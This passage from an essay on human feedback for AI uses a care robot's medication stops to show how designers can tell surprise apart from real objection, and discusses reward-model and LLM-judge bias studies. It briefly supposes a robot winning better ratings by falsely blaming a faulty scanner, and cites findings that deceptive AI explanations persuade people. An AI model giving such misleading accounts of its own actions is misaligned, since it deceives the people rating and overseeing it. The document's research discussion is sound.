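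Lang and Forré model what people believe happened, not what they expected beforehand. The nurse may know exactly why the robot stopped and still be startled. Designers could extend the model by treating surprise as a feature that affects her feedback but not the true value. If *s* is the value of stopping, *m* the value of leaving medicine unattended and *k* the effect of each bit of surprise, her two original scores give

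s + 4k = −1

m = −1

These equations don't determine *s*, which could be +1 with *k* at −0.5, or −1 with *k* at 0. Her later score of +1 for the familiar stop implies the first solution, provided that the stop's value hasn't changed and that it brought her 4 bits of surprise the first time. If she had read the memo about label checks and fully expected the stop, her original −1 was a genuine objection.

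## Which tests show what a particular reaction expresses?

When a nurse gives the robot's stop a low score, designers usually don't know what she had read or expected. They can learn more by changing something, such as what she knows, how often the robot stops or what they ask her, and checking whether her reaction changes. The table shows what six such tests should find if her reaction expresses only surprise, only disapproval or only a judgment of value.

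| Test | Surprise | Confusion | Dislike | Judgment of wrongness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record her prediction before the outcome | She frowns only if she thought a stop unlikely | She may frown at a stop she predicted if she can't see the reason | She frowns whether or not she predicted it | She frowns whether or not she predicted it |
| Vary expectedness and correctness independently | She frowns at unexpected stops, right or wrong | She frowns when the reason is hidden | She frowns whenever the alarm sounds | She frowns at stops she thinks wrong, expected or not |
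| Repeat the stop | The frown fades | The frown fades once she works out the reason | The frown may fade, persist or deepen | The frown may fade, but she still thinks the stop wrong |
| Explain the stop and ask again | She has no objection before or after | Her objection disappears | She still dislikes the alarm | She still objects, unless she learns a relevant new reason |
| Ask separately about surprise, clarity, liking and wrongness | High surprise | Low clarity | Low liking | High wrongness |
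| Ask what it should have done instead, and why | "Nothing different" | "I don't know. Why did it stop?" | "Stop, but quietly" | "Hand it over, because the numbers match" |

Real reactions are often mixtures, and each test can mislead.

### Record the prediction first

Before each delivery, a tablet by the bed could ask the nurse how likely the robot is to hand over the medicine. A probability is more useful than a yes or no, because a nurse who thinks a handover 55 percent likely would answer yes, and so would one who thinks it 99 percent likely. If the robot then stops, the surprise is about 1.2 bits for the first nurse and 6.6 bits for the second.

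Suppose the nurse gives a handover a 94 percent chance, so the robot's stop gives her about 4 bits of information. Her frown may express surprise, but she would also frown if she thought the stop was wrong, so we learn little about which it expresses. A colleague who has read the memo about label checks gives a handover only a 10 percent chance, and he frowns just as hard when the robot stops. Surprise can explain very little of his frown. The test is therefore most useful when people react badly to something they predicted.

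Asking for a prediction can change the reaction. A nurse who has just thought about whether the robot might stop may be less startled when it does, so it is better to ask before only some deliveries. "What do you think it will do?" is a better question than "What do you expect of it?", which she could answer with what it ought to do. If she frowns less at a stop she predicted, she may still disapprove of it, because surprise can strengthen an existing objection.

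### Vary expectedness and correctness independently

The robot's mistakes are usually rare. The designers could separate error from rarity, as Schiffer and colleagues did with their knots, by making some correct actions unexpected and some mistakes expected. They would have to do this in a training room with a dummy in the bed, because nobody should give real patients the wrong medicine for a test.

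In the training room, the robot stops at nearly every mismatched name for one week and hardly ever for another. Sometimes the hospital numbers differ too, and the nurse thinks a stop is right. At other times the numbers match, and she thinks a stop is wrong. Here are some invented averages for how strongly she frowns, from 0 to 10:

| | Numbers differ, so she thinks the stop right | Numbers match, so she thinks the stop wrong |
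|---|---|---|
| **Stops are common** | 1 | 4 |
| **Stops are rare** | 4 | 7 |

Rarity adds 3 points in both columns, and matching numbers add 3 points in both rows. The original stop was rare and came with matching numbers, so surprise would account for about as much of her frown as disapproval. If the bottom right figure were 10 instead of 7, rarity would add more to her frown when she already objected, and the designers could not divide the frown neatly between surprise and disapproval.

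The test's result depends on how well the designers understand what the person expects and what she thinks is correct. They can check her expectations by collecting her predictions. To check what she thinks is correct, they need her own standard, because she may think a stop is wrong even if it follows the robot's instructions perfectly.

The tests also have to keep the outcome the same. Nobes et al. (2023) describe a story with two endings that was otherwise identical. People thought a character deserved more blame and punishment when another man in the story turned out to be an innocent family friend. If the dummy's monitor shows a medical emergency after some stops and not others, the nurse may be reacting to the emergency. Ending each scene before anyone learns what happened to the patient avoids this.

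### Repeat the behavior

Surprise should fade as the robot keeps stopping, and so should confusion if repetition helps the nurse work out the reason. Dislike is less predictable, since she might get used to a shrill alarm or find it harder to bear every morning. A reaction that fades may have been a real objection, because people also react less strongly over time to acts they still condemn.

*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 people, who judged a transgression less severely after repeatedly encountering the same description of it. They read the descriptions within a few minutes. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) tested whether the effect survives in daily life. For 15 days they texted people headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company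 harming animals. On the 16th day, 607 people rated eight new headlines and eight they had seen before. Counting that day, they had seen the old ones 2, 4, 8 or 16 times.

On a scale from 0 to 100 for how unethical the wrongdoings were, people gave an average of 79.40 to those they had seen before and 80.85 to new ones. This 1.45-point difference was about half as large as in comparable laboratory experiments. Each doubling of the number of views lowered the rating by about 0.55 points, or 2.2 points for 16 views. The texts contained nothing that excused the companies.

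Pillai and colleagues also asked how angry each act made people and how unusual it seemed. In their statistical model, lower anger accounted for about 0.97 points of the drop and lower unusualness for about 0.25. This suggests that most of the softening came from lower anger and only a little from the acts seeming less unusual, though such a model can't prove causation.

The effect is also small. If the nurse's rating of how wrong the stop was falls from 80 to 78 over a month, she almost certainly still objects. A fall from 80 to 10 is too large for this effect to explain, so she may have been rating her surprise, or she may have learned that the stops prevent mix-ups. Her face is less reliable evidence of her judgment than her rating is, because a frown can disappear completely while the judgment stays, as it did for the nurse who had watched the unfair washing order for ten years.

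### Explain the behavior and ask again

Showing the nurse the two names should clear up any confusion but leave her dislike of the alarm unchanged. It should also leave any objection based on the matching hospital numbers unresolved, because she learns nothing new about the numbers.

An explanation can change people's minds without giving them a good reason. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) collected 23,840 judgments from 1,192 people, and found that deceptive AI-written explanations persuaded them more than accurate and honest ones did. Repetition makes the problem worse. Pillai and colleagues asked people how believable false headlines were, and the average rating was 51.12 out of 100 for repeated headlines and 47.33 for new ones. A nurse who reads "Stopped for your patient's safety" twenty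 times may come to believe it whether or not it is true.

Those studies measured belief, but a persuasive account can also soften moral reactions. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes six experiments in which people read about an offender's past. Reading it reduced blame for acts ranging from intellectual arrogance to multiple homicides, although people still thought the offender could have chosen differently. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) found a "positivity bias" in how people revise moral judgments when new information reframes what someone did. They attribute it partly to information that points to causes outside the person.

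Someone can blame a killer less after hearing about his childhood and still think the killing was just as wrong, so these experiments don't show that people came to approve of murder.

The kind of explanation matters too. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, a human or robot partner led people into danger during a simulated military mission. If the partner said it had failed to detect the threat, people's views of its ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered. If it said it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk, only part of their trust recovered. It is reasonable to trust a partner less after learning that it knowingly risked your life. But a care robot might therefore get better ratings by blaming a faulty scanner than by admitting that it had deliberately withheld medicine.

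A person may keep a rating low after an explanation because they don't believe it, so the low rating doesn't prove a considered objection either. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, showed 292 people a human or a robot offering a cookie, sometimes with $2 for eating it. Both said they had cookies left over from a meal with friends. On a 7-point scale, people rated this story's plausibility at 5.45 for the human and 2.75 for the robot. Those who found it more plausible suspected fewer bad intentions, trusted the speaker more and were more likely to take the cookie. Lebrun and colleagues didn't vary the explanation, so perhaps trusting people found the story easier to believe.

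The designers could test whether an explanation merely persuades the nurse by also explaining a stop that was plainly a mistake, such as one where both name and number matched. If her ratings of the justified stop and the mistaken one both rise from 3 to 7, the explanations are persuading her regardless of what the robot did. If only her rating of the justified stop rises, she is more likely to be weighing the reason.

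### Ask about each thing separately

The designers could also ask the nurse four questions: "How surprised were you?", "How clear was the reason?", "How much did you like the way it stopped?" and "Was it wrong to stop?"

The last test needs careful wording. Malle (2021) notes that researchers have measured "moral judgment" with very different questions. According to *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026), people give intentions and outcomes different weight depending on whether they are judging wrongness, blame or punishment, and a bad outcome can also change what they think someone intended. Asking how much the robot is to blame is therefore a poor substitute for asking whether it should have stopped.

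Even when questions are well worded, a rater's judgment on one can affect their answers to the others. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark specific errors in chatbot answers. Some of the answers had been written for a different request. These were less relevant, but no more likely than the others to be factually wrong or to contradict themselves. The crowdworkers still marked them down for factual errors and contradictions.

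Hosking and colleagues then used hidden instructions to make chatbots write confidently or hesitantly, and checked 300 examples themselves for comparison. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the tone was confident. So tone affected even their answers to the narrow question of whether the facts were right. The chatbots are long out of date, but there is little reason to think people have since stopped being swayed by a confident tone.

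Giving each question to a different person would help less than one might hope. The people who marked errors in this study never gave an overall score, but Hosking and colleagues suspect that they still formed a quick impression of the whole answer and let it influence their other judgments.

On the ward, the designers could test whether the nurse's dislike of the alarm affects her rating of wrongness by changing only the alarm. If her rating drops when the robot stops with a soft chime, it probably includes some of that dislike. But she might think a shrill alarm wrongs the sleeping patient in the next bed, so it would be worth asking her.

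### Ask what it should have done, and why

Suppose the designers ask the nurse what the robot should have done instead. She says, "It should have checked the hospital number. It's the same man, and he's been in pain for an hour." They ask what it should do if the numbers differ, and she says it should stop, so they also learn what to build. She has named a different action, given reasons for it and applied them consistently to another case, which are some of the marks of a judgment of wrongness.

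The question can influence the nurse's answer because it implies that the robot should have done something else, so the options should include "nothing". Alicke (2018) also describes "blame validation", in which people revise the evidence to fit an initial impulse to blame. A nurse who was only startled might decide afterwards that the robot had endangered her patient, so the follow-up question about a similar case matters.

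Some real objections will fail this test. A patient may be sure that the robot treated him badly without being able to say what it should have done. Articulate people will also seem to have more moral objections than others, when they may only be better at explaining them.

### Matched examples for reward models

When designers already have a hundred thousand ratings and can't interview everyone who gave them, they can test the reward model they trained on those ratings. They give the model two answers that differ in one feature and check whether that feature affects the model's choice more than it affects people's choices.

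*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests the effects of length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness separately. A language model rewrote answers to add one of these features, then rewrote them again without it, so that both versions had similar polish. On average, reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges in 39.4 percent of cases.

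To correct the models, the researchers took pairs of answers that both lacked the feature, added it to the answer people had rejected, and trained the models to keep preferring the other answer. Disagreement with people fell to 32.5 percent. The average gap between how often models and people favored a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models improved most on vagueness and jargon.

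The correction increased disagreement for two features, from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. The models had already favored lists about as often as people did, so the extra training taught them to undervalue a feature people liked.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a larger test called JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases. They began with pairs of answers in which people had identified the better one. In most of the tests they made the worse answer more appealing, for instance with a confident tone or an authoritative citation, or by telling the judge that most people preferred it. They then counted how many of a judge's originally correct choices became wrong. Leaving out choices that were wrong from the start helps separate bias from incompetence. Among 18 judges, the share of correct choices that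 became wrong ranged from 10.2 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4 percent for Prometheus-7B-V2.0.

Zhou and colleagues also trained new judges on examples in which the tempting features usually came with wrong answers. The table compares reward models given ordinary training with ones given this "bias-aware" training.

| Base model and training | Correct choices that flipped | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on altered pairs |
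|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bias-aware | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, bias-aware | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

This is a large improvement for a small loss of accuracy on the original pairs. But a judge that ignored tone and citations should do about equally well with and without them, and the retrained judges did 5 to 6.5 points better with them. These judges may have learned to treat such features as signs of a bad answer, and would then also mark down a confident good answer. The rewriting may also have made the worse answers easier to spot.

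Zhou and colleagues don't include unfamiliarity among the 12 biases. They discuss the "familiar knowledge bias" that Park and colleagues described, but classify it as an error because, they argue, a judge who prefers the familiar answer has misunderstood the request. Their results therefore don't show whether matched examples would remove a typicality bias.

### Subtracting too much

A cheaper correction would be to measure how much ratings rise with predictability and subtract that amount from the reward. The difficulty is that predictable text may also be better. If *L* is an answer's average log-probability per token, a simple model is

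rating = value + αL

value = cL + everything else that matters

Here α is the raters' bias, and *c* is how much predictability really helps the reader. Ratings then rise by α + *c* for each unit of *L*. As with the surprised nurse's scores, we can't separate α from *c* using the ratings alone. Designers who subtract the whole slope remove the real benefit to the reader along with the bias.

Suppose the robot's plain message about the mismatched label is 2 units more predictable than the one about "nominal discordance". The plain message is worth 1 point more because the nurse can understand it at a glance, and bias adds another 0.5, so its rating is 1.5 points higher, or 0.75 points per unit of predictability. If the designers subtract 0.75 points per unit, the two messages get the same rating, and the robot has no reason to choose the one she can understand.

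Hosking and colleagues found that raters tended to give complex answers higher scores. When the researchers checked the facts themselves, they found that the complex answers also contained fewer errors. Penalizing complexity to correct the raters' apparent bias could therefore have pushed a model toward less accurate answers.

Matched examples avoid this only if the two versions are equally good. The designers could show nurses the same stop twice, once with a caption saying the robot does this every day and once with a caption saying it never has before, and train the reward model to score both equally. Equal scores seem right for a stop that prevents a mix-up. They would be wrong for the delivery that came at nine instead of eight, because part of the nurses' complaint was that nobody had told them about the change. It is safer to ask people to judge both versions and train the model to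 match the difference they endorse, which won't always be zero.

### Choosing one test

Written answers are fairly cheap to collect. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid most of their judges $1 to make a comparison and briefly justify it, which took three or four minutes. With three judges for each of 100 pairs, one feature cost $300. Surveying the same people repeatedly costs far more. Pillai and colleagues offered each person up to $10 for just over two weeks of texts and a survey, or up to about $6,000 in total for the 607 people who finished. They needed that many people to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 1.4 points out of 100.

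Recording nurses' predictions takes a few seconds per delivery, but someone has to plan it in advance, because a nurse who has already seen the robot stop can't give an unbiased estimate of how likely that was. Varying whether the robot's actions are expected and whether they are correct is the hardest test to run on a ward, because the designers must build up expectations over days, stage mistakes safely and take nurses away from patients.

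If the designers can run only one test and can talk to the nurse, they should ask her what the robot should have done instead, and why. Suppose her frown is equally likely to mean surprise, confusion, dislike or a judgment that the robot acted wrongly. With a perfect test for surprise, the designers would still have to guess among the other three meanings whenever she wasn't surprised, so they would be right half the time overall. Asking her would work better even if her answers revealed the right meaning only 60 percent of the time.

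The choice is different for a brain decoder or a camera, which people use so that they don't have to keep asking questions. For these, the money is better spent on testing a small group before the robot starts learning, varying whether the robot's actions are expected independently of whether they are correct. A decoder that responds as strongly to an unexpected correct stop as to an unexpected wrong dose, and hardly at all to an expected mistake such as medicine left unattended every day, is mainly detecting surprise. The designers could still use it to decide when the robot should explain itself, but not to score its actions.
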